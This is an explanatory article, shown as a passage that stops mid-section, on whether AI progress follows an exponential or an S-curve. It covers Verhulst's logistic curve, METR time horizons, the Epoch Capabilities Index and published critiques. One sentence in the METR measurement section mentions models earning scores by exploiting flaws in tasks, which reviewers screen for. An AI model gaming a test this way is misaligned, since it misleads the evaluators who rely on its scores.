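# S-curves and exponentials in forecasts of AI progress

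## Exponential growth, S-curves and the argument about AI

Exponential growth and the S-curve are two models of how a quantity rises over time, and forecasters use both to project progress in artificial intelligence (AI) from its past record. A quantity grows exponentially when it grows at a constant percentage rate, so that each doubling takes the same time. An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts out exponential, slows as it nears a ceiling and then flattens. Its best-known form is the logistic curve. Far below the ceiling the two models give almost the same numbers, so a steep rise in AI capability is compatible with both. They diverge later, and much of the dispute over how seriously to take AI forecasts is about which one progress will follow.

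The chart at the centre of the dispute comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the working time a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that the abilities that bear on AI research are also getting harder to measure.

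Some critics reject METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's curve with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found the extrapolated task lengths 33 and 41 times too long at a success rate of 80%. Naam objects to what the benchmark measures, whereas people who make the S-curve objection can accept every point on the chart and still deny that the next points will continue the line.

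### The two equations

Let A stand for capability and t for time. In the exponential model, capability grows in proportion to the level it has already reached:

dA/dt = kA, with the solution A(t) = A₀e^(kt)

Here dA/dt is the speed of growth, or the capability gained per unit of time, and A₀ is the starting level. The growth rate, k, is the speed of growth as a fraction of the present level. Because k is constant, so is the doubling time, which is ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k. If k is 0.173 per month, a quantity doubles every four months, growing eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two years. The curve gets steeper on an ordinary graph, even though the percentage rate never changes. The same growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis multiply the quantity by the same factor.

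The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gets from this equation to the S-curve by subtracting one term, kA²/K, which stands for an effect like overcrowding. The term is tiny at first and dominates in the end. Rearranged, the equation reads:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), with the solution A(t) = K / (1 + ((K − A₀)/A₀)e^(−kt))

K is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens, and the factor (1 − A/K) is the share of that ceiling still to be reached. When capability (A) is at 1% of the ceiling, it grows at 99% of its unimpeded rate, a difference hardly anyone would notice. At 50% of the ceiling it grows at 50% of that rate, and at 90% of the ceiling it grows at 10%.

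Percentage growth on a logistic curve thus slows from the very beginning. Absolute growth behaves differently. It keeps speeding up until capability reaches K/2, because the larger base more than makes up for the falling rate, and only then does each month begin to add less than the month before. That moment is the inflection point. It arrives at

t = ln(K/A₀ − 1) / k

and after it the curve bends towards its plateau, the flat stretch near the ceiling. A plateau is easy to picture as a kind of failure, but it is the highest part of the curve, and capability that has reached it stays there.

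Neither equation allows k itself to rise. If AI speeds up its own development, growth may for a time be faster than exponential.

### Verhulst and the first ceilings

The logistic equation comes from the study of population. Thomas Malthus had argued that a human population, left to itself, multiplies at a constant rate. Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer turned statistician, saw that extrapolating such growth indefinitely would give impossible numbers. According to J.S. Cramer's *The origins and development of the logit model* (2003), Quetelet asked his pupil, the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, to look into the problem. Verhulst added a term for the increasing resistance to further growth and experimented with its form. With a simple quadratic term, growth depends on both the current population and the room left for more.

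Verhulst published the idea in a four-page note in 1838, and showed that the curve agreed very well with the population of France, Belgium, Russia and the English county of Essex up to 1833. In a fuller paper of 1845 he named the curve "logistic", without saying why, and used it to calculate population ceilings. He made the curve pass through three observed points, which for Belgium were the populations of 1815, 1830 and 1845. Belgium had 4,247,113 inhabitants in 1830, and Verhulst calculated a maximum of 6,583,700 and put the midpoint of the curve in 1807, almost forty years before his paper, according to Linacre (1993), in *Why logistic (sigmoid) ogive and not autocatalytic curve?*.

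Verhulst calculated a limit of 40 million for the population of France, which had 58.7 million people when Cramer wrote. In 1847 he changed one assumption, the correction term, which raised his limit for Belgium by more than two fifths to 9.5 million. Belgium had 10.2 million people when Cramer wrote. The American biologist Raymond Pearl and his deputy Lowell Reed, a mathematician by training, arrived at the same curve in 1920 without knowing of Verhulst. Their curve fitted the United States census well from 1790 to 1910 and gave a limit of 197 million, but the population later reached about 270 million.

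These populations show that a curve can match decades of data closely and still give a poor ceiling. But there are only a handful of them, each fitted by hand through three points, which is too little evidence to conclude that estimated ceilings always come out too low. Chemists used the same equation for reactions in which the product speeds up the reaction while the supply of raw material is fixed. Their task was easier because they could weigh the raw material beforehand. Verhulst had to infer his limit from the growth itself, as AI forecasters mostly do.

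### A worked example

Suppose that the best AI models have a capability of 1 today on an arbitrary scale, that capability doubles every four months, and that a large effect on the world becomes possible once it reaches 100. The four-month doubling time is close to the 131 days that METR found for the period since 2023. If growth stays exponential, capability reaches 100 after 6.6 doublings, or nearly 27 months.

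Now put a ceiling on the growth and leave k as it is.

| Ceiling (K) | Inflection point | Level after 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months | After 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 months, at level 5 | 4.7 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 27 months, at level 50 | 7.5 | 39 | 84 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 40 months, at level 500 | 7.9 | 60 | 339 | 804 |
| None (exponential) | None | 8 | 64 | 512 | 4,096 |

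(Strictly, four months is the doubling time that growth would have without a ceiling. With a ceiling of 10, the first doubling already takes 4.7 months.)

When exponential growth is rapid, even a much higher ceiling doesn't delay the inflection point for long. The ceilings in the table differ by a factor of a hundred, but the inflection points are only 27 months apart. Multiplying by ten takes about 3.3 doublings, so a tenfold higher ceiling delays the inflection point by a little over 13 months here. Even a ceiling of one million would put it only 80 months away, less than seven years from now.

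If capability doubles every four months, sceptics are right not to expect the pace to last for decades, since thirty years of it would mean ninety doublings. But small errors in dating the inflection cause large errors in estimating the ceiling. A forecaster who places the inflection 13 months too early, a small error in a forecast of this kind, underestimates the ceiling roughly tenfold.

The inflection point lies at half the ceiling, so only one doubling remains after it. Growth from 1 to a ceiling of 1,000 takes about ten doublings, and about nine of them are over before absolute growth starts to slow. Someone who waits for a visible bend before taking the curve seriously will therefore have waited through nearly all of the doublings.

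### What the slogan leaves open

People usually state the S-curve objection as a slogan: all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. Gordon Moore (2003) gave an older version about computer chips in *Keynote Transcript*, telling an audience of chip engineers that "no physical quantity can continue to change exponentially forever" and that their job was to postpone the end of exponential growth. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants that the slogan is technically true but denies that anyone can tell from it when growth will stop.

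People who use the slogan often mean more than its literal content. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts its summary by stating that everything that looks exponential eventually runs into limits. It then says that AI will do so "quite soon", and concludes that the risk is therefore smaller and that people have more time to adapt. Arguments like this one combine three separate claims: that growth must end some day, that it will end soon, and that it will end at too low a level to matter.

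Growth must almost certainly end some day. Moore once plotted the semiconductor industry's revenue against the output of the whole world economy, and the two lines crossed in 2017, which he said clearly could not happen. Forecasters who expect an extreme acceleration of AI also accept that growth must end. Ord studies equations in which capability goes to infinity in a finite time, but he expects something to stop the real process before then. However, growth ends under every ceiling in the table, and would also end under a ceiling of one million, so the fact that it must end is no reason to prefer the row with 10 to the row with 1,000.

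The claim that growth will end soon needs evidence about timing, as Moore's own record shows. He never doubted that chip features would stop shrinking at some point, but he remembered thinking that one micron was about as far as the industry would get, and later that a quarter of a micron might be the end. By the time of his speech, factories were producing chips at 90 nanometres, less than a tenth of his first limit. For AI, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the absence of any visible slowdown as a reason for fitting an exponential to its data. That evidence is weaker than it may sound, since an S-curve far below its ceiling would look the same. A case for an early end has to rest on causes. The forum post names some, including computing power, data and the limited predictability of the world. Such an argument can succeed, but it has to show that these limits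 will take effect within a particular number of years.

Whether growth levels off too low to matter depends on both the ceiling and the threshold. In the example, the threshold for a large effect is 100, so a ceiling of 10 rules that effect out. With a ceiling of exactly 100, capability approaches the threshold but never reaches it. With a ceiling of 1,000, capability passes the threshold almost as early as the exponential does.

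Neither an early end to growth nor a low ceiling implies the other, though the two are easy to confuse. A sceptic might predict that AI progress will pass its inflection point within three and a half years. If the ceiling is 1,000, the prediction is correct, but capability will by then have risen 500-fold, far past the threshold. Conversely, if capability doubles only every four years under a ceiling of 10, the inflection point is almost thirteen years away, yet the large effect never comes.

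The argument for continued exponential growth has the same gap. A person who extends the exponential to 100 assumes that the ceiling lies well above 100, which past growth alone does not establish. Ord defends such models only modestly, arguing that an equation may hold over a limited range and still be a good model within it. For a forecast of AI, it matters whether that range includes the levels at which the world changes.

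### The order of work

A forecaster first has to choose a measure of capability, since one measure may flatten while another keeps rising. They then fit both an exponential and an S-curve and check how well the data distinguish the two. Verhulst's experience suggests that the fit will leave the ceiling very uncertain, so the forecaster next looks at how earlier trends ended, and then at the physical and economic limits that could set a ceiling for AI. They also have to allow for AI speeding up its own development, which could change the growth rate on which all the dates above depend. They need a range of ceilings before they can usefully compare them with the thresholds that matter. They then have to translate capability into effects, which also depend on how fast people and institutions adopt a technology. Finally, they give each model a weight and combine the models in a single forecast.

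## Choose the measure of progress

The same progress can look exponential, linear or S-shaped, depending on which quantity a forecaster plots. Suppose capability in the worked example doubles every four months with no ceiling. Each new model takes a fixed test on which a model with capability A scores A/(A + 10), so a capability of 10 earns 50%.

| Months from now | Capability | Doublings since today | Test score |
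|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 9% |
| 12 | 8 | 3 | 44% |
| 24 | 64 | 6 | 86% |
| 36 | 512 | 9 | 98% |
| 48 | 4,096 | 12 | 99.8% |

The test score follows a logistic curve exactly, with an inflection point at 13 months, although the growth of the underlying capability never slows. The number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of capability, rises in a straight line. Capability reaches the threshold of 100 at the same time as the number of doublings reaches 6.6 and the score reaches 91%, so the choice of measure changes the shape of the curve but not the date when the threshold is reached.

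Every percentage score must eventually flatten, because no model can score more than 100%. A score that flattens near the top shows only that the test has too few hard questions left. To learn whether models have stopped improving, a forecaster needs a harder test that still separates new models from old ones. A score that stalls at 60% is stronger evidence that they have stopped, if the remaining questions have correct answers.

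Reliability can mislead in the other direction, by making a large improvement look small. A system with a 99% chance of getting through any given minute without an error runs for an average of 100 minutes before it makes one. At 99.9% the average is 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, and at 99.99% it is about a week. A rise of less than one percentage point in reliability has therefore made error-free running time a hundred times longer. With a reliability of p per minute, the average running time is 1/(1 − p) minutes, which goes to infinity as p approaches 100%. If engineers removed the last source of error next March, a chart of running time would shoot up to infinity that month, while a chart of reliability would level off at 100%. The more useful chart depends on the user. Someone who wants to leave the system alone for a week cares about running time, but someone who checks every minute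 of its output anyway gains little from the step from 99% to 99.99%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon avoids the limit of percentage scores because it sorts tasks by how long they take people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that researchers, engineers and businesspeople widely share the resulting chart. It quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the underlying test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

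To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays skilled contractors, with an average of about five years of experience, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. METR then runs each AI model six times on every task. A computer scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model earned its score by exploiting a flaw in the task.

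METR next fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. In symbols, the chance of success on a task of length t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since P is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic curve shows how a single model's chance of success varies with task length, not how progress slows over time. The growth trend appears only when METR plots the horizons of many models against their release dates.

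The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, at t = h × 4^(−1/β). The forum user tdo (2025) reports in *tdko's Shortform* that on the original version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8. Extended further, the curve gives a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of half a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar.

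If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate per minute, its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon, but it is actually 5.5 times as long. METR's results for single tasks suggest that this is because GPT-5's failures depended much more on the particular task than on chance errors along the way. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

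A time horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent cannot reach a long horizon by completing many short tasks. The human times are for people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. An employee who knows the code would often need less time.

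### From the 2025 paper to the November 2026 update

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 enlarged the task set from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, many of them because their descriptions were confusing or their scoring had errors.

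With the new tasks, the doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but the one since 2023 fell by a fifth, from 165 days to 131. Most of the models were the same in both calculations, but their estimated horizons changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the later ones makes the trend line steeper. METR's uncertainty ranges for the two doubling times overlap, so the revision is not alarming, but it is a reason to distrust any argument that depends on whether the doubling time is four months or five.

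By November 2026 this set of tasks had also become too easy for the best models. The update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

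Models did poorly on the new open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design evaluations for its researchers to use, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models for coding and mathematics, rewarding answers that a computer can check. This is much harder to do for a skill like choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

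Judgment is also improving, though nobody can yet say how fast. Faisal notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, a task on which every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These are verbal grades on a handful of tasks, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. A forecaster who applies the 3.6-month figure to judgment assumes that the two kinds of work improve at the same rate.

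### Why the Epoch Capabilities Index looks linear

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, deals with bounded scores by joining many benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark is informative only over a limited range, since weak models score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%. But the ranges overlap, and many models have taken several tests. The index gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts the model's score as

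score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

An algorithm then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Because capabilities and difficulties are on one scale, two models can be compared even if they were scored on different tests. The scale's zero point and unit size are conventions.

The formula also explains why the index tends to rise in a straight line. A model's index score is in the exponent, so adding a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. On the test in the table above, the odds of success are A/10, so they grow eightfold every year along with capability, and their logarithm rises by the same amount every year. An index built on that test would rise in a straight line even though capability was growing exponentially. A linear ECI and an exponential time horizon can therefore describe the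 same models, and forecasters convert one into the other.

Faster progress appears as a steeper line on such a scale. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment that found Anthropic's models had advanced on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. This result also depends on which models are plotted. The forum user dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a one-off jump, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matched the data well. That slope would still be an acceleration within METR's range.

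AI progress may have accelerated more in some skills than in others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems that models had to solve without external tools, showed no acceleration, but it had too little early data for a firm comparison.

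Some sceptics hold that AI progress is linear and that only the resources behind it grow exponentially. They argue that returns to resources are logarithmic. If a model's score S depends on the resources R used to build it as S = a ln R, then each fixed gain in score requires multiplying the resources by a fixed factor. When resources grow exponentially at a constant rate g, the score rises linearly, by ag per unit of time.

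The algebra is right. It also implies that the score would rise ever more slowly if developers could no longer multiply their resources but only add to them, and forecasters should take that possibility seriously. But "linear" describes the score, and a score of this kind has no natural unit. It can rank models, but it doesn't show whether ten more points make a model slightly more useful or ten times as useful. In the example, the effect on the world arrives in the same month on both plots, at 6.6 doublings on the straight line and at 100 on the exponential. Someone who expects only mild consequences because the line is straight needs a separate argument about how points translate into consequences.

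### Whether every doubling is the same size

The time horizon has a natural unit, the working hour, but difficulty need not rise evenly with hours. METR fits its curve by assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption. Using results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, he fitted a spline, a flexible curve, relating human time to difficulty for AI. The curve is close to a straight line over most of its length, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do thirty-minute tasks. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it requires a much larger gain in ability.

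Models have already passed the range where the time horizon doubles with relatively small gains in ability. On METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7 one of about an hour, so some of the growth between them took little improvement in ability. Critics can fairly discount that part of the trend, but the growth since then is harder to discount because each doubling beyond 30 minutes takes a larger gain in ability. If the horizon has kept doubling at the old pace, ability on Fithian's scale has been rising faster than before.

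Long time horizons are hard to measure because there are too few long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, and when a model passes most of the hard tasks, the time horizon has the same weakness as a percentage score near 100%. The longer tasks in the November update ease the shortage, but most of their human times are estimates.

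Errors in the human times affect the level of the horizons more than their trend. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which derives horizons from a different benchmark, also says that differences between human baselines should affect levels more than doubling times. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so in the worked example it would move the date of the large effect by about five months. The trend itself could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the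 long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

Cotra doubts that the time horizon is a meaningful concept for very long tasks. One person has to debug a failing program alone because each step depends on the last. A month's work is easier to split up, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller pieces that different people can do in parallel. If large projects were just bundles of 80-hour tasks, agents that reliably did 80-hour tasks could handle projects of any size, and a one-year horizon would mean little. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project and because dividing it well may itself take months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring such work by the calendar time a large team of people would need.

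### Benchmark tasks and real work

Naam objects that METR's tasks are tidier than the work AI companies give their own models. Faisal reports that, at 80% success, Naam puts the real-work horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Naam converted the same models' ECI scores into METR horizons of about six hours for Google's model and nearly nine for OpenAI's, then divided these by the real-work horizons to get his ratios of 41 and 33. He also found the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, more than 100 times too high.

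METR expected some gap. It says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably span several orders of magnitude. Part of the gap may also come from how task length is defined. If the companies' task lengths are based on employees who know the code, a task they count as 30 minutes might take METR's newcomers two hours.

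One of the three replies from critics that Naam lists is that the ECI may be the wrong measure for the comparison. This objection has some merit, because his benchmark figures are conversions and any error in the conversion carries over into the ratios. Another is that Anthropic, which has released less data of this kind, may be far ahead. That could affect a comparison with the best model anywhere, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each model with itself.

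The remaining reply is that some of the tasks may be impossible. As a rough calculation, if nobody could do 15% of the tasks employees assign, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the feasible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With GPT-5's curve, that would make the 80% horizon 5.5 times shorter and the 50% horizon only about a third shorter, with no change in the model's skill. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon.

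Results at 50% are therefore a useful check, and OpenAI's look much better. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours. That is still ten to twenty times shorter than the working week in METR's update, although the tasks differ and the models may too. Results also varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. This need not contradict Naam, since a model can complete some tasks that take several days and still fail on more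 than a fifth of the short ones.

The gap is real, though its size depends on the reliability level and the mix of tasks. For a forecast, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. If capability on real work is 33 times lower than the benchmark suggests but doubles just as fast, it needs five more doublings in the worked example, and the large effect comes after 47 months instead of 27. If it also doubles only every eight months, the effect is almost eight years away. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months at one company is thin evidence for a growth rate, and the 80% horizon is the figure that impossible tasks distort most. But if further data supported this part of his case, it would change a forecast more than any other part.

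### Matching the measure to the question

Forecasters should choose a measure based on the effect whose timing they want to predict. For a forecast of when agents will take over a certain kind of office work, the best evidence is their success on samples of that work, at the reliability an employer would accept. A 50% horizon suits work in which a person reviews each result and a failed attempt does little harm. For an agent that runs a payroll without supervision, the time it can run without an error is a more relevant measure. When a computer can check a mathematical proof, one success in a hundred attempts may be enough, and even a 50% horizon understates what the model can contribute.

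To find out whether progress is accelerating, a forecaster can use the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon, since a constant error in the level doesn't affect the slope. If the tasks change, the forecaster has to re-test the older models on the new tasks. For the narrower question of whether training itself is still improving, the forecaster can use log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a base model predicts unseen text.

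Forecasts of AI speeding up its own development need particular care, because research combines easily checked work, such as coding, with judgment. A trend from coding tasks alone could make it seem that AI will do the whole job sooner than it will. Many recent models of this feedback loop track computational efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply, rather than intelligence. Ord points out that this avoids the very difficult problem of measuring intelligence, but describes a growing supply of AI workers whose ability stays the same. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, since developers could also use that labour to make the AI more intelligent.

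## Fit the curves and see what the data can tell apart

Once forecasters have a measure, they can fit an exponential and an S-curve to the same points and compare the fits. Early in a trend, the comparison does very little to show which curve is right, because the logistic equation gives nearly exponential growth when the measure is far below its ceiling.

### The gap between the two curves

Let x be the fraction of the ceiling that capability has reached, so that x = A/K. The logistic solution can then be rearranged as

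x / (1 − x) = Ce^(kt), where C = A₀/(K − A₀)

While x is tiny, 1 − x is almost 1, and capability is almost exactly KCe^(kt). Call this the matching exponential, E. It is the curve that the logistic follows at the start and later falls away from. Since A = Kx and E = Kx/(1 − x), dividing one by the other gives

A / E = 1 − x

So a logistic curve at a fraction x of its ceiling lies exactly that fraction below its matching exponential. With the four-month doubling time of the worked example, the gap opens like this:

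| Fraction of the ceiling reached | Position relative to the exponential | Delay behind the exponential | Time from the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% below | 0.1 months | 27 months before |
| 10% | 10% below | 0.6 months | 13 months before |
| 25% | 25% below | 1.7 months | 6 months before |
| 50% | Half as high | 4 months | At the inflection |
| 75% | A quarter as high | 8 months | 6 months after |
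| 90% | A tenth as high | 13 months | 13 months after |

Even at the inflection point, capability on the S-curve is only four months behind the exponential, a delay that one postponed product launch could cause. The gap then widens quickly. After years in which the data couldn't tell the two curves apart, they can do so within about a year of the inflection, when most of the doublings are already over.

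In practice the comparison is harder than it looks in the table, because the forecaster doesn't know the matching exponential in advance and has to estimate k from the same points. An exponential with a slightly lower k can account for part of the shortfall.

The ceiling is even harder to estimate. Since K = A/x, where x is the shortfall, a forecaster who finds the latest model 10% below the extrapolated exponential will put the ceiling at ten times the present level. If that measurement could be off by ten percentage points either way, the shortfall could be anywhere from 20%, which would put the ceiling at five times the present level, to zero, which would mean no ceiling. METR chose not to fit a logistic curve to its time horizons partly because, when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes".

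### How precise the measurements are

Errors in time horizons are much larger than ten percentage points. Cotra reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The top of that interval is 12.5 times the bottom, and the exponential is also 12.5 times the logistic when the logistic has reached 92% of its ceiling. One measurement with that interval can't distinguish uninterrupted exponential growth from an S-curve that is nearly flat.

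Adding long tasks narrows the uncertainty only until models become too capable for those tasks to measure well. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the upper bound was 5.5 times the estimate.

An error that raises every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope of the trend. That is why ErnestScribbler found the doubling time much more stable than the horizons. But an error confined to the long tasks bends the curve, because only the newest models can do those tasks. If METR's guesses for the longest tasks were half the true human times, the newest models' horizons would come out half as long as they should. A logistic curve falls short of its early exponential by the same factor at its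 inflection point. If the guesses were instead twice the true times, they would hide a real inflection.

Errors of that size are quite possible. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) is a statistical reanalysis on the forum LessWrong. In a comment under it, a statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both a guessed and a measured time, only 60% of the guesses were within a factor of three of the measurement. This is hearsay about a subset of tasks, but most of METR's longest tasks had only a guessed time.

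### A sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic S-curve to METR's data and concluded that the inflection point had already passed. They used METR's original 170 tasks and the 15 models that METR had labelled as the frontier of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The logistic curve with the smallest squared errors had its inflection on 6 June 2025 and a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

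METR had also tried a logistic curve in its March 2025 paper and had placed the inflection far in the future. A later fit, with eight more months of new models and a different fitting method, placed it in the past. This shift alone is a reason not to trust either date.

Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation for a slowdown. They split capability into base abilities, which come from scaling up models and data, and reasoning, which comes from training a model to work through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview introduced such training in September 2024. In their equation the two multiply:

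h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here h is the time horizon, b and r are S-curves for base abilities and reasoning, the two constants set their weights, and r counts only for models with reasoning switched on. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base abilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base abilities were flattening just as reasoning became the main source of growth, so their combined growth looked like one unbroken exponential. It would also follow that growth ends without another breakthrough.

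They supported the idea with a theorem about the product of n S-curves, each with its inflection a fixed time α after the one before. In simplified form:

- Before the first inflection, the product grows like e^(nt).
- Between the first and last inflections, it is roughly exp(−(α/2)(n − t/α)²).
- After the last inflection, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

The growth rate of the middle expression is n − t/α, which is about the number of components that have yet to flatten. With five components, the rate starts at 5 and falls to 4, 3, 2 and 1 as they flatten one after another.

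The theorem is correct, but it assumes a fixed list of components that all grow from the start. The percentage growth of their product can only fall. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability instead sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, as one would expect if a new component had joined the list. The forecast therefore depends on whether another component of that size will arrive. Ge and colleagues accept this and say that only knowledge of the field can answer the question.

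### What the squared errors are worth

The gap between errors of 27 and 340 is less decisive than it looks. The horizons in the data are a few hours at most, so the unit must be minutes, and the typical misses are about 5 and 18 minutes. Three features of the comparison also favour the S-curve whether or not growth is slowing.

The test is in-sample, meaning that it scores the curves on the same points used to fit them. A logistic curve has a third parameter, its ceiling, and when the ceiling is very high the curve is practically an exponential. The best logistic therefore always fits these points at least as well as the best exponential.

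Minimizing squared error in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A 10% error on GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes adds 188 to the sum of squares, while predicting zero for a model with a five-minute horizon adds only 25. GPT-2, with a horizon of seconds, hardly affects the fit. The curve is in effect fitted to the last few models, whose horizons are the least certain.

Finally, METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10% error counts the same for every model. The curve explains 98% of the variation on that scale. Ge and colleagues instead scored it by squared error in minutes, which METR had not fitted it to minimise. An exponential fitted to minimise that error would, by definition, have scored 340 or better, and Ge and colleagues should have compared the S-curve with that exponential.

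The results for the two-component model have a similar problem, which makes their ranking poor evidence about the shape of progress. The model's error was 204 with S-curves for base abilities and reasoning, 512 with flexible splines, and 2,875 with exponentials. But if γ₂ is close to zero, the version with exponentials turns into METR's curve, whose error was 340. The exponential version's much larger error must come from fitting it to successes on single tasks instead of to horizons.

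Ge and colleagues concede much of this. They list the in-sample scoring, the extra parameters and the unequal fitting methods as limitations, and say that the multiplication of components still needs testing and that two components may be too few. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the forecasts are. *Position*, the later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, is less tentative. Its full title says AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially", and its abstract still places the inflection in the past.

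### What later models did to the curve

The curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection, so an inflection on 6 June 2025 implies a ceiling of twice the horizon on that date. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of 92 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had one of 110. A curve that passes close to both has a ceiling of a little over three hours.

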